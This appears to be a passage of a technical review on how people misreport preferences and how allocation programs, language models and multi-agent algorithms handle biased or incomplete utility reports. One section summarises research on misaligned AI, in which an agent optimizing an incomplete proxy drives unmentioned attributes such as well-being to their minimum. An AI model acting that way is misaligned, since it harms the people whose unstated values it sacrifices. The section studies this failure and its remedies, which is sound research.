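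In the simulation, this method raised the value of a student's schedule by 19.3 percent over the form alone. When the simulated students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the value rose by 14.2 percent. The margin of error on the first figure was 6.5 points, so the two methods may be equally good. About a quarter of the simulated students were worse off than with the form alone.

The language model answered about 72 percent of the comparisons correctly when it had to list the courses in each schedule and consider how they overlapped before choosing. Without these steps, its accuracy fell to about 60 percent and the gain in value was no longer statistically significant.

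The researchers simulated the students, their true values and their mistakes on the form, so only the language model's answers were real. They also had a language model write the descriptions from the students' true preferences. Its instructions listed every group of courses that overlapped or went well together, and told it to leave none out. The experiment therefore removed omissions from the descriptions, although omission is one of the main mistakes the method is supposed to correct. Real students would have to remember what they care about, and people who list their objectives for a decision miss nearly half of those they later recognise as relevant. But the method still worked when the researchers shortened the descriptions.

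The researchers also gave every course unlimited capacity, so students did not compete for seats and could have any five courses. The 19.3 percent gain is therefore not directly comparable with the gains in the earlier simulation, where seats were scarce.

To see how accurate the answers need to be, the researchers replaced the language model with a program that gave wrong answers at random.

| Correct answers | Change in the value of the student's schedule |
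|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

Many unreliable answers can thus help more than a few good ones, but only if at least about 60 percent are correct. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues prove that the student's true utility function remains the best fit to the answers as long as more than half are correct. When only 55 percent were correct, however, students did worse than with the form alone, so 300 answers were too few for that guarantee to help.

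Random errors also seem to do less harm than the language model's errors. The program with 70 percent accuracy produced a larger gain than the language model with 72 percent accuracy, though the margins of error just overlap. A language model that misreads one sentence about two courses may get every comparison involving them wrong, and such errors don't cancel out.

The main experiment used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose above 80 percent in a pilot with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, but the researchers stopped because of the price. Newer models will probably misread fewer descriptions. But if a student forgets to mention that they can't take morning classes, even a model that reads descriptions perfectly would need a follow-up question to find that out.

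## Simulated teams of people and software agents

The students in the course studies all filled in the same kind of form, but reports are less uniform in a team of people and software agents. An agent, here a program that belongs to the team, can give an exact value for every robot or satellite on offer, while a person will probably name a few favourites and guess at the numbers. Paruchuri, Varakantham and Scerri (2010), in *Effect of human biases on human-agent teams*, simulated such teams to find out how much harm these differences do. They wrote formulas for simplification and overstatement, applied them to randomly generated values, and used an algorithm to allocate the resources. The benchmark is each member's values before the formulas distort them, which are known exactly but don't come from real people.

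### Two biases as formulas

Let p(d) be a member's true value for option d and p′(d) the value the member reports. In thresholding, the member sorts options into a few grades. Someone might call any meeting between one and five o'clock good and any other time bad, despite preferring two o'clock to four. With thresholds t₁ > t₂ > …, the report is:

p′(d) = the member's highest value, if p(d) > t₁

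p′(d) = t₁, if t₂ ≤ p(d) ≤ t₁

and so on down the list. In a top-k report, the member gives values only for the k most preferred options:

p′(d) = p(d) if d is among the top k, and 0 otherwise

Exaggeration uses the same short list but inflates the values on it:

p′(d) = S × p(d) + A if d is among the top k, and 0 otherwise

S multiplies each value, and A adds a fixed amount to it. Paruchuri and colleagues are thinking of people who exaggerate subconsciously, for instance because they believe their own task is critical to the team. A variant adds random noise to the values before the member picks the top k, so an unimportant option can replace a favourite on the list.

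The formulas would change one member's values for five machines as follows.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 | Machine 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Thresholding at 5, 2 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Top-2 report | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggeration with k = 2, S = 5, A = 0 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thresholding also overstates utilities, since it raises each one to the top of its grade. The factor of 5 in the last row matters only if a program compares these numbers with someone else's.

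### An algorithm that uses only rankings

Paruchuri and colleagues treat the team's task as a distributed constraint optimization problem (DCOP), in which each member controls one or more choices and the members exchange messages to find the combination with the highest total value. They use two such problems, resource allocation and event scheduling. In resource allocation, each member can have one resource and no two members can share. In event scheduling, everyone at a meeting has to agree on a time, and nobody can be in two meetings at once.

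A member scores each option like this:

score(d) = L × conflict(d) + p(d)

Here conflict(d) is 1 if the option clashes with another choice and 0 if it doesn't, and L is a negative number so large that no preference can outweigh it. The Distributed Stochastic Algorithm (DSA) then works in rounds:

1. Each member starts with a random option.
2. Members tell their neighbours, the members whose choices could clash with theirs, which option they currently hold.
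3. Each member works out how much its score would rise if it switched to its best option and everyone else stayed put.
4. If the score would rise, the member switches with a fixed probability. Otherwise it stays.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until nobody wants to switch or time runs out.

The probability in step 4 prevents deadlock. If two members on the same machine always switched, they would collide on the next machine, switch back and collide again.

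Because L outweighs everything else, a member rules out the options that clash and takes the highest-ranked one that remains. How much better that option is than the next doesn't matter. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that if two sets of values rank every member's options in the same way, DSA reaches the same result with both, given the same random choices. They prove this round by round. If the members start a round with the same options under both sets of values, then the same options are free of conflict and the same one ranks highest for each member, so each member's move is also the same.

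### Two people and two machines

Suppose Anna and Ben each need a machine. Anna values machine X at 10 and machine Y at 8, while Ben values them at 9 and 2. A program that maximises their total value gives X to Ben and Y to Anna, for 9 + 8 = 17. The other assignment is worth 10 + 2 = 12. If Anna reports 50 for X and 0 for Y, the program compares 50 + 2 with 9 + 0 and gives X to Anna. Anna gains 2, Ben loses 7, and the true total falls to 12.

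Anna's new numbers don't affect DSA, because X is still Anna's first choice. But DSA also doesn't account for how badly Ben needs X. If Anna starts on X and Ben on Y, Anna has no reason to move and Ben can't move without a clash, so DSA settles on 12. If they start the other way round, it settles on 17. If they start on the same machine, each is equally likely to be the one who switches, so 12 and 17 are equally likely. DSA therefore reaches 17 half the time and 12 the other half, whether or not Anna exaggerates.

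Maximum Gain Message (MGM), a similar algorithm, does use the size of a preference. As Zivan, Regev and Yeoh (2024) explain in *Ex-Ante Constraint Elicitation in Incomplete DCOPs*, neighbours tell each other how much they would gain by switching, and only the one with the most to gain switches. If Anna and Ben both start on X and report honestly, Anna loses 2 by moving to Y and Ben loses 7, so Anna moves and the total is 17. If Anna claims that she would lose 50, Ben moves instead.

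The table gives the true total, averaged for MGM and DSA over the four equally likely starting positions.

| | Both honest | Anna reports 50 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising the sum | 17 | 12 |
| MGM | 15.75 | 13.25 |
| DSA | 14.5 | 14.5 |

In this example, DSA is the best of the three if Anna exaggerates and the worst if both are honest. The figures also assume that the program still gives Anna machine Y after she values it at 0. If the program treated zero-valued options as useless, Anna would get nothing whenever Ben held X, and the total would be 9.

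The theorem requires a report to preserve the whole ranking, including ties. A top-k report makes all the options below the top k equal, and thresholding also creates ties. Paruchuri and colleagues had no proof for such reports, so they ran simulations.

### How much short lists cost the team

The simulated teams had 5 to 300 members in resource allocation and 5 to 500 in scheduling. Half the members were simulated humans, who gave top-k reports with k between 0 and 3. S was 1, 5 or 10, and A was always 0. Each setting had 500 random problems.

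The next table shows how much true value a team of 100 lost compared with DSA's result when everyone reports fully and accurately. The team had 70 resources to share, and S was 1.

| Who gives short reports | Choices reported | Loss if zero-valued options are unusable | Loss if they stay usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 32% | 12% |
| Everyone | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Humans | 2 | 4% | under 3% |
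| Everyone | 2 | 14% | under 3% |

Most of the 32 percent loss comes from how the program treats blanks. If humans report nothing and the program treats a blank as "useless", only the 50 agents receive anything and at least 20 of the 70 resources stay idle. Letting the program hand out unlisted resources reduces the loss to 12 percent, even though the humans give no more information about what they want. Wharton's course program also counted blanks as zero. A designer who expects short lists should probably treat an unlisted option as acceptable unless the person rules it out.

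The losses with two choices are small compared with those from random assignment, a reasonable worst case. Random assignment lost between 20 and 50 percent compared with DSA, depending on the size of the problem. DSA itself lost up to 25 percent compared with the best possible assignment when resources were scarce, but less than 1 percent when they were plentiful. A team with scarce resources might therefore gain more from a better algorithm than from fuller reports.

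Errors in the top two also did limited damage. In the scheduling problem, Paruchuri and colleagues added noise equal to a quarter of the maximum value. The team lost 3 to 4 percent when the noise was in the humans' preferences and 6 to 7 percent when it was in everyone's. Team size made almost no difference.

Paruchuri and colleagues attribute these small losses to the number of good solutions. In large problems, many members got one of their top few options, and many different assignments had nearly the same total. To test this, they swapped the options of randomly chosen pairs of members in DSA's assignments. Each swap reduced the total by a smaller percentage in large teams than in small ones. But a swap involves two members, which is 40 percent of a team of five and less than 1 percent of a team of 300, so the percentage loss would fall with team size even if large problems had no more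 good solutions than small ones.

A steady total can also hide large changes for individuals. In the scheduling problem with 500 members, top-two reports from the humans changed about 364 assignments on average, while the team's total fell by less than 5 percent. Someone who loses a convenient meeting time is worse off even if a colleague gains one.

### Who gains from exaggeration

Paruchuri and colleagues tested exaggeration in a scheduling problem with 100 members. In one version, only the humans reported just two choices and inflated their values, while the agents reported all their true values. In the other, everyone sent short, inflated reports. The figures are average changes in true value compared with full, accurate reports.

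| | Humans only, S = 1 | Humans only, S = 5 | Humans only, S = 10 | Everyone, S = 5 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team | about −2% | −4% | −5% | −1% to −2% |
| Agents | −2% | −13% | −14% | −2% |
| Humans | −2% | up to +5% | up to +5% | up to −2% |

The team's loss looks modest because it averages a large loss for the agents and a gain for the humans. Exaggeration helped the humans at both S = 5 and S = 10. Paruchuri and colleagues report similar results for resource allocation, so the advantage was not limited to scheduling. Their conclusion that members with biased reports had no consistent advantage or disadvantage therefore fits only short lists without exaggeration. When only the humans sent such lists, they sometimes did badly in resource allocation and made small gains in scheduling.

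The last column suggests how agents would respond if their designers cared only about the agents' own results. By exaggerating too, agents cut their loss from 13 or 14 percent to 2 percent and eliminated the humans' gain. Both groups were then slightly worse off than if everyone had reported fully and honestly.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theorem. When A is 0 and k is 2, a member's report has the favourite first, the second choice second, and everything else tied at zero, whether S is 1 or 10. DSA should therefore produce the same assignments in both cases, but the agents' loss rises from 2 to 14 percent. The agents reported their true values, so their loss can't come from inflated numbers in the scoring.

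A cap on claims could explain part of the discrepancy. Paruchuri and colleagues limited how much value a member could claim for any one resource. With a cap of 30, the exaggerated values of 50 and 40 in the five-machine table would both become 30. The member's first and second choices would then tie, and the theorem would no longer apply. But this tie should hurt the humans, because they would no longer switch from their second choice when their first became free. It doesn't obviously explain why the humans would gain or why the agents would lose so much.

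The pattern looks more like the result of a program that adds or compares values across members, as in the first two rows of the machine example. Scheduling may need a step of this kind, because an attendee who moves a meeting alone will clash with the others. But exaggeration had similar effects in resource allocation, where members can move alone. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. For DSA as the paper defines it, the proof is more reliable than these simulations. The simulations may be a better guide to algorithms that use the size of a preference.

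### From simulated humans to real ones

No people took part in the study. A "human" was a team member whose values went through the formulas, so the simulations can't show how many options people would list or how much they would exaggerate. Exaggeration factors of 5 and 10 are well above the average ratios, about 1.2 to 3, of what people say they would pay to what they actually pay.

For both biases, Paruchuri and colleagues cite only the ski study by Huber, Ariely and Fischer. Its participants weighted the main attributes too equally and gave too much weight to bad levels. A top-k report does nearly the opposite, since it removes all differences among the less attractive options. The study also did not test whether people exaggerate what they want. The formulas are plausible assumptions about people, but nobody had tested them.

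Except in the tests with noise, the simulated humans also always knew their own favourites. A real person can get these wrong by overlooking an attribute, like the renter who forgot to consider how loud the flats were and put the wrong one first. The advice that people can safely report only their top two choices therefore depends on their getting those two roughly right.

The simulated members probably competed less than real ones would, because the simulation drew each member's values separately. If each member's favourite is equally likely to be any of the resources, about 82 percent of members in a team of 100 with 500 resources have a favourite that no one else shares. With 70 resources, about 24 percent do. Real colleagues often want the same meeting room or the same Tuesday morning, and will then clash even when there are enough rooms and times for everyone. Paruchuri and colleagues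 acknowledge that other allocation problems may have fewer good solutions, and suggest looking for cases in which a few solutions are much better than the rest.

Adding members' values into a team total also requires a common scale. The simulation drew each member's values from a different distribution and then added them as if they were in the same units. With real people, no one could tell whether a member who reports higher numbers is exaggerating, needs the resources more, or uses the scale differently.

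### Choosing which values to ask for

William Yeoh, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, and several co-authors have since studied a related problem. They treat missing values as unknown rather than zero, and look for the questions most worth asking. They usually work with costs instead of utilities, so lower numbers are better.

Tabakhi, Le and colleagues, in *Preference Elicitation for DCOPs*, consider a program that schedules household appliances in a group of homes. The program starts with an estimate of how much residents would dislike running each appliance at each time, expressed as a normal distribution based on past data. It can ask about only some of these preferences. One rule for choosing questions takes into account the chance that another time would suit the resident better than the program's best guess. Compared with random questions in simulations, rules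 of this type reduced the error by about 30 percent in the household problem and about 11 percent in randomly generated networks.

In this model, each answer replaces an estimate with the resident's true cost. If real residents overstated their discomfort, the program would discard a reasonable estimate based on past behaviour and treat the inflated answer as the true cost.

In *Incomplete Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Tabakhi, Yeoh and Zivan let the program ask questions during its search and charge it for each one. In problems with ten agents and 43 unknown costs, the program asked about 40 of them on average when questions were free and 18 when they were charged for, while the solution cost rose from 52 to 60. Adding a rule that estimates the cost of completing a partial solution reduced the number of questions to 13, with a solution cost of 62. Like the top-two reports,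 these results suggest that a program can often find a decent solution from a fraction of people's preferences, at least if their answers are correct.

Zivan and colleagues later criticised this way of penalising questions, because a program that has searched a long time for a hotel might reject the best one over the effort already spent finding it. They instead limit each agent to a fixed number of questions. With 180 questions per agent and half the costs known at the start, MGM found better solutions than DSA, although DSA usually does better when all costs are known. A designer who chose MGM for this reason would lose DSA's protection against exaggeration.

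Questions also differ in how much they annoy people. In *Preference Elicitation with Interdependency and User Bother Cost*, Le, Tabakhi and colleagues (2018) give each question a "bother cost" and limit the total. In their example, asking how likely someone is to use a kitchen outlet from noon to 2 p.m. counts as 2 points, and asking about a light from 4 to 8 p.m. counts as 3. The second question covers two time slots and uses fewer points than two separate questions would. But if the user answers with a single number, both slots get the same value, so the question simplifies the preference. The program fills in the remaining values by assuming that preferences for similar devices follow similar patterns. An inflated answer about one lamp could therefore raise the estimates for other lamps that the user never mentioned.

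Le and colleagues explicitly assume that users are honest, meaning that they give the same answer to two questions about the same preference. A person who always doubles the truth would meet this definition. In *The Smart Appliance Scheduling Problem*, Tabakhi, Yeoh and Fioretto ask users how satisfied they are with whole schedules, so users don't have to value each appliance separately. These users were also simulated, and a formula based on comfort and energy prices determined their satisfaction, with no bias in the answers. These studies show how to choose good questions for people who answer accurately, but they don't test whether the same questions would work with people who don't.

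People could also state their preferences in ordinary words instead of numbers. Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, argue that a numerical cost may be an unnatural way to express a preference, and let people give written instructions instead. In one version, a language model reads the instructions and chooses a member's move in each round of DSA. In a test where ten agents had to coordinate their colours, this method's average cost was 88 with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, compared with 75 for ordinary DSA using the correct costs and 161 for random choices. The researchers derived the correct costs from the instructions, so the test measures how well the model follows an instruction but not whether the instruction matches what a person wants.

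Language models can also make mistakes in the coordination itself. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents generally coordinated better when given part of a known algorithm as pseudocode than when they had to devise their own procedure. The tasks, such as pairing up as many agents as possible, involved no personal preferences.

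Exaggeration is also a problem in another method that Mahmud and colleagues tested. Two agents exchange tables of costs and revise them over several rounds. If they still disagree, the program can use the average or the higher of the two figures. Under either rule, an agent can raise the joint figure by reporting an enormous cost for an option it mildly dislikes. Mahmud and colleagues suggest keeping all costs within a fixed range, mainly so that different agents' numbers are comparable. This would limit how much one agent could raise the joint figure, but an agent could still report the maximum cost for everything except its favourite.

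## When a wrong utility function does little harm and when it does much

A wrong utility function does harm only if it changes what someone chooses. The harm is then the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one, so it depends on the options as well as the size of the error. The simulated teams usually lost less than 5 percent of their total value by giving short reports, while the simulated students lost about 20 points out of 100 through reporting mistakes.

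### Flat maxima

A smooth curve is nearly level around its peak, so someone who aims for the peak and misses slightly loses almost nothing. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) analyses this "flat maximum" in experiments that pay people for accurate answers. In one example, a person judges which of two objects is brighter and earns a cent for each correct answer. The best rule is to name the first object whenever it seems more than 50 percent likely to be brighter. If all degrees of confidence are equally common, using any other threshold between 25 and 75 percent reduces expected earnings by at most about 8 percent. Higher pay increases the loss in cents but doesn't change the percentage.

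Von Winterfeldt and Edwards saw this insensitivity as a problem for experimenters, because people who depart from the best rule are paid only slightly less. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats it as an advantage. If several models perform about equally well, a designer can pick the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

### Equal weights and conflicting attributes

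Psychologists found a similar insensitivity in attribute weights. Dawes, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reviewed cases in which weighted sums predicted outcomes better than human judges did, even though the weights were random apart from having the right sign. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) worked out how badly equal weights can do. If every pair of n attributes has the same correlation r, then across all the options:

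squared correlation of equal-weight and true scores ≥ (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With four attributes and r = 0.5, the two sets of scores must correlate at 0.79 or more, whatever the true weights are.

These results come from prediction, where the aim is to score every option fairly well, whereas a renter only needs to find the best flat. Suppose the true weights are 0.7 for rent and 0.3 for size, but the renter weights them equally. In one imaginary town, cheaper flats also tend to be larger (a correlation of 0.88 between a flat's scores on rent and size). In another, larger flats cost more (−0.98).

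| | Value of rent | Value of size | True score | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First town:** flat 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Flat 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Flat 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Flat 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| **Second town:** flat 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flat 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Flat 7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Flat 8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

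Equal weights lead to the wrong flat in both towns. The renter loses 0.01 in the first (about 1 percent) and 0.17 in the second (22 percent), if a flat with the worst rent and size counts as zero. The error in the weights is the same, but the flats differ more in the second town. In general:

loss = Σᵢ (true weightᵢ − used weightᵢ) × (value of best optionᵢ − value of chosen optionᵢ) − margin

Under the wrong weights, the chosen option leads the best one by a margin of 0.05 in both towns. In the second town, the loss is the sum of each weight error times the difference between the two options on that attribute, minus the margin, or 0.2 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.6) − 0.05 = 0.17. A small error in the weights can therefore do much harm only if the best and chosen options differ greatly on some attribute.

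McClelland (1978) argued in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* that real decisions usually resemble the second town. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Nobody needs help to reject a dominated option. The remaining options involve trade-offs, so their attributes tend to conflict even if the attributes in the full list did not.

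Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, give an example with eight imaginary cars whose scores on four attributes they drew at random. All the correlations between attributes were positive, but after they removed four dominated cars, one correlation was −0.89. With true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car scored 78.7, but equal weights picked one that scored 65.1, a loss of 17.3 percent. Equal weights would have picked the same car from the full list, despite the positive correlations there. The loss was this large even though the scores under true and equal weights correlated at 0.90 across the four remaining cars.

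To see how the loss grows with the error, McClelland assumed a large set of options along a smooth curve, x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two attributes. When a is close to 1, any gain on one attribute means a similar loss on the other. When a is 8, an option exists that is nearly the best on both. For a = 2 the curve is part of a circle, and the formula for the share of the best possible utility that someone keeps by using weights ŵ instead of the true weights w reduces to:

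share kept = (w₁ŵ₁ + w₂ŵ₂) / (√(w₁² + w₂²) × √(ŵ₁² + ŵ₂²))

For true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, this gives the following losses.

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.3% |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 10.6% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 (reversed) | 40% |
| 1 and 0 (minor attribute omitted) | 5.1% |
| 0 and 1 (major attribute omitted) | 68% |

The second row shrinks the gap between the weights to 60 percent of its true size, about as much as the agents in the ski study did. On this curve, such flattening does little harm because the weights are still in the correct order. Forgetting the major attribute does far more harm than any amount of flattening. The harm also depends on the shape of the curve. Equal weights lose at most 8.3 percent when a = 8, but up to 46.7 percent when a = 1.1.

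Evidence from longer lists of attributes also suggests that order matters most. In a simulation by Seaver that Stillwell and Edwards report, the true weights for five attributes were in the ratio 81 : 49 : 25 : 9 : 1. Across the undominated options, scores based on the much flatter weights 9 : 7 : 5 : 3 : 1 correlated with the true scores at 0.96, equal weights at 0.51, and weights in the reverse order at −0.16 or lower. McClelland describes a real case in which the Automobile Club of Southern California weighted 11 attributes of 24 cars. Equal weights picked a car that scored 59 by the club's own weights, while the best car scored 68. Weights based only on the club's ranking of the attributes picked the best car. However, "best" here depends on the club's stated weights, which may not have matched what it wanted.

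### Omitted attributes and an agent that keeps optimizing

A renter who forgets about noise when choosing from a list of flats will at worst get the loudest one on it. If a program designs the flat instead, and its instructions cover only rent, commute and size, it can save money by leaving out all the sound insulation. In the loss formula, the difference between the best option and the chosen one then no longer has a fixed limit.

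*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this situation mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes all use a shared resource, so they can't all increase without limit. The person gives an agent a substitute utility function, or proxy, that covers only some of the attributes. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

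Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The figures below use an invented starting point and assume that none of the four can fall below zero.

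| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent first makes the designers better off, then leaves them worse off than at the start. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could still turn some of it into revenue or engagement. Driving these attributes to their minimum doesn't always leave the designers worse off. If the site had started at 1, 1, 3 and 3, its initial utility would have been 8, and the same final state would have been an improvement.

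Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person ends up below any given level of utility, including the starting level, under two conditions:

- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. The authors define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from one more unit of the resource spent on it:

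sensitivity = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the attribute, U is utility and C is the use of the resource. The first condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the effects of the attributes add up, and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource. Each extra unit of revenue then adds less and less utility for the resources it takes away from well-being. Without diminishing returns, leaving out an attribute can be harmless. For example, if utility is s₁ + s₂ and the limit is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, an agent whose utility function includes only s₁ can shift all of the resource from s₂ to s₁ without lowering total utility, as long as it wastes nothing.

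One remedy is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided the person values the included attributes correctly. This is difficult because the agent would have to protect many things that nobody has told it about.

The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. This does not help if the agent can waste resources, because it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue before the person can react. In that case the safest instruction is to switch the agent off immediately. If the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, the person can ensure steady improvement by always including the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, but keeping them in the proxy after all four attributes have reached 5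 causes harm.

The two remedies work best together. At each step, the agent trades off only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest constant. From the same starting point, it would first balance revenue against diversity, raising utility from 16 to 19.5, and then balance engagement against well-being, raising utility to just under the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads to the best possible state if utility has no increasing returns and the resource limit is similarly well behaved.

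These remedies assume that people can't list everything they care about but always know which attribute matters most at the moment. This assumption fits a designer who can't measure well-being but can see it falling. It fits less well with people who forget their own objectives, because they may not notice a forgotten attribute declining until the damage is severe.

### Inflated values for one person and for several

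The harm from overstatement depends less on the optimizer than on which values a person inflates. Inflating every value by the same factor doesn't change what someone choosing alone will choose, as long as the value of doing nothing is inflated too. A renter who doubles the value of all the flats on offer but not of their current home may move for no good reason.

Selective inflation can change the choice. Flats A and B in the first section had true values of 0.59 and 0.55, so the renter will choose B if they report its value as anything above 0.59. The loss is 0.04 whether they report 0.60 or 6. On a longer list, though, a larger exaggeration could put a much worse flat on top. Inflating the value of A, the best flat, does no harm if the renter is simply choosing between flats.

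A wrong utility function can do harm when the choice involves risk, even if it ranks the outcomes correctly. Suppose the renter can take flat A now or wait for a better one worth 0.9, with a 60 percent chance of getting it and a value of 0 otherwise. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is less than A, so the renter should take A. If the renter reports 1.0 for the better flat, waiting appears to be worth 0.60, which is more than A, and a program will recommend waiting.

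When a program adds up several people's values, one person can also change the result by inflating all of their own values by the same factor. Suppose the renter and a flatmate will share either A or B. The renter values A at 0.59 and B at 0.55, and the flatmate values them at 0.40 and 0.50. The true totals are 0.99 for A and 1.05 for B, so the program should pick B. If the renter triples both values, the totals become 2.17 and 2.15, and the program picks A. Doubling them would not be enough, because the flatmate's preference for B is 2.5 times as strong as the renter's preference for A, so the factor must be greater than 2.5.

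More generally, if one person multiplies every value by c and everyone else is honest:

loss in the true total ≤ (c − 1) × that person's gain

If one person overstates their values by a factor of 1.2, the group loses at most a fifth of what that person gains. For consumer goods, the amount people say they would pay is, on average, about 1.2 times what they actually pay. At a factor of 3, the group can lose up to twice what the exaggerator gains. If everyone inflates their values by the same factor, the choice doesn't change. Adding the same amount to one person's value for every outcome also has no effect, since it raises all the totals equally.

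### Why the two simulations disagree

The simulations by Paruchuri and colleagues and by Soumalias and colleagues differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain the gap between their results. Each group tested some possible reasons within its own simulation.

| Possible reason for the larger loss in course allocation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone misreports, not just half the group | Team loss rose from 4% to 14% when everyone listed two choices and blanks were unusable | Tested for teams |
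| Reports contain noise as well as omissions | Team loss rose from about 2% to 3–4%, or 6–7% with noise in everyone's reports | Tested for teams |
| Some courses overlap or go well together | Students lost 14.5 points without such effects and 19.5 with them | Tested for courses, but the size of the mistakes also changed |
| There are fewer near-equal solutions | Students lost 15 points with six popular courses and 19.5 with nine | Partly tested |
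| Each person needs several items, not one | No direct comparison | Inference |
| The program uses values, not just rankings | No direct comparison | Inference |

The first row explains much of the gap. All the simulated students made mistakes, and the course program counted blanks as zero, so the closest match among the team results is the 14 percent loss, not the usual loss of under 5 percent. The match is still rough because that team had only 70 resources for 100 members.

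Relative to the scale of the values, the noise was similar in size in both simulations, but it affected different things. For the teams, it affected only which two options made the list. The program still received the true values of those two, so it ranked them correctly. For the students, noise distorted every value they reported, and the program added those values together. The small effect of noise on the teams therefore doesn't show that noise was harmless to the students.

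Soumalias and colleagues also scaled all the students' mistakes up and down, and average utility fell steadily as the mistakes grew. When they halved the settings that controlled the mistakes, reports contradicted pairwise choices about half as often, and each contradiction was a fifth as serious. But they scaled omissions and noise together, so we can't tell from this test which did more harm.

Near-equal solutions reduce the loss because a mistake between two equally good options costs nothing. If two courses each have a reporting error with a standard deviation of 23 points, the expected loss from choosing the one with the higher reported value is:

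expected loss = g × Φ(−g / 32.5)

Here g is the true difference in value, 32.5 is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected loss is 2.2 points when the courses differ by 5 points, 5.5 when they differ by 25, and 0.6 when they differ by 80. Errors do the most harm at intermediate differences, because choosing the worse course loses little when the difference is small and is unlikely when the difference is large.

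The teams' results fit this account. In the largest resource-allocation problems, nearly all of the 500 runs with a given list length lost about the same percentage, so the average was not low despite a few very large losses. The course results fit it too, since more popular courses mean more competition and probably fewer good alternatives. But Soumalias and colleagues did not count near-equal schedules, and changing the number of popular courses also changes students' preferences.

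One plausible reason the percentage loss is larger for course schedules than for team assignments is that the program has to go further down each student's list. Many team members received one of their top few choices, so errors about their tenth choice never mattered. A student needs five courses, often can't get all the favourites, and depends on accurate values for the alternatives. The program must also compare one excellent course with two good ones, and the Wharton students were less accurate about differences in value between courses than about rankings. The number of courses alone doesn't explain the larger percentage loss, because five courses give a student more chances to lose points but also add to the schedule's total value.

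In the course simulation, mistakes also mattered far more than the method of allocation. Wharton's program beat a simpler benchmark method by only 2.8 points, about a seventh of the loss caused by the mistakes. A direct test of the bundle explanation would apply the students' mistakes to the team members, first with one resource each and then with five.

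## How an automated agent can model and correct biased reports

A program that takes stated utilities at face value copies people's errors into its own choices. But a report can be wrong and still informative, like a thermometer that reads a few degrees too high. An agent that knows roughly how people misreport can use Bayes' rule to work back from the report to the utility:

P(u | report) ∝ P(report | u) × P(u)

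P(u) is the prior, the probability the agent gave to each possible utility u before the report. P(report | u) is the response model, an assumption about how likely each report is from someone whose true utility is u. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies the two probabilities for every possible u, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

### Hearing 9 and expecting 7

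Suppose a machine is worth either 9 or 3 to a team member, with equal probability, and the team member reports a value of 9 to the agent. Everyone who values the machine at 9 reports 9, but so do half of those who value it at 3.

| True value | Prior | Chance of saying 9 | Product | Probability after hearing 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/3 |

The agent should expect the machine to be worth 9 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 7 to the member who said 9. If it knows that the machine is worth 8 to a colleague, it should give the machine to the colleague. An agent that believed the report would give the machine to the member who said 9, for an average value of 7.

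The size of this correction depends on both the report and the prior. Only members who value the machine at 3 ever report 3, so the agent should not adjust that report. If only one member in five valued the machine at 9, a report of 9 would imply an expected value of 5.

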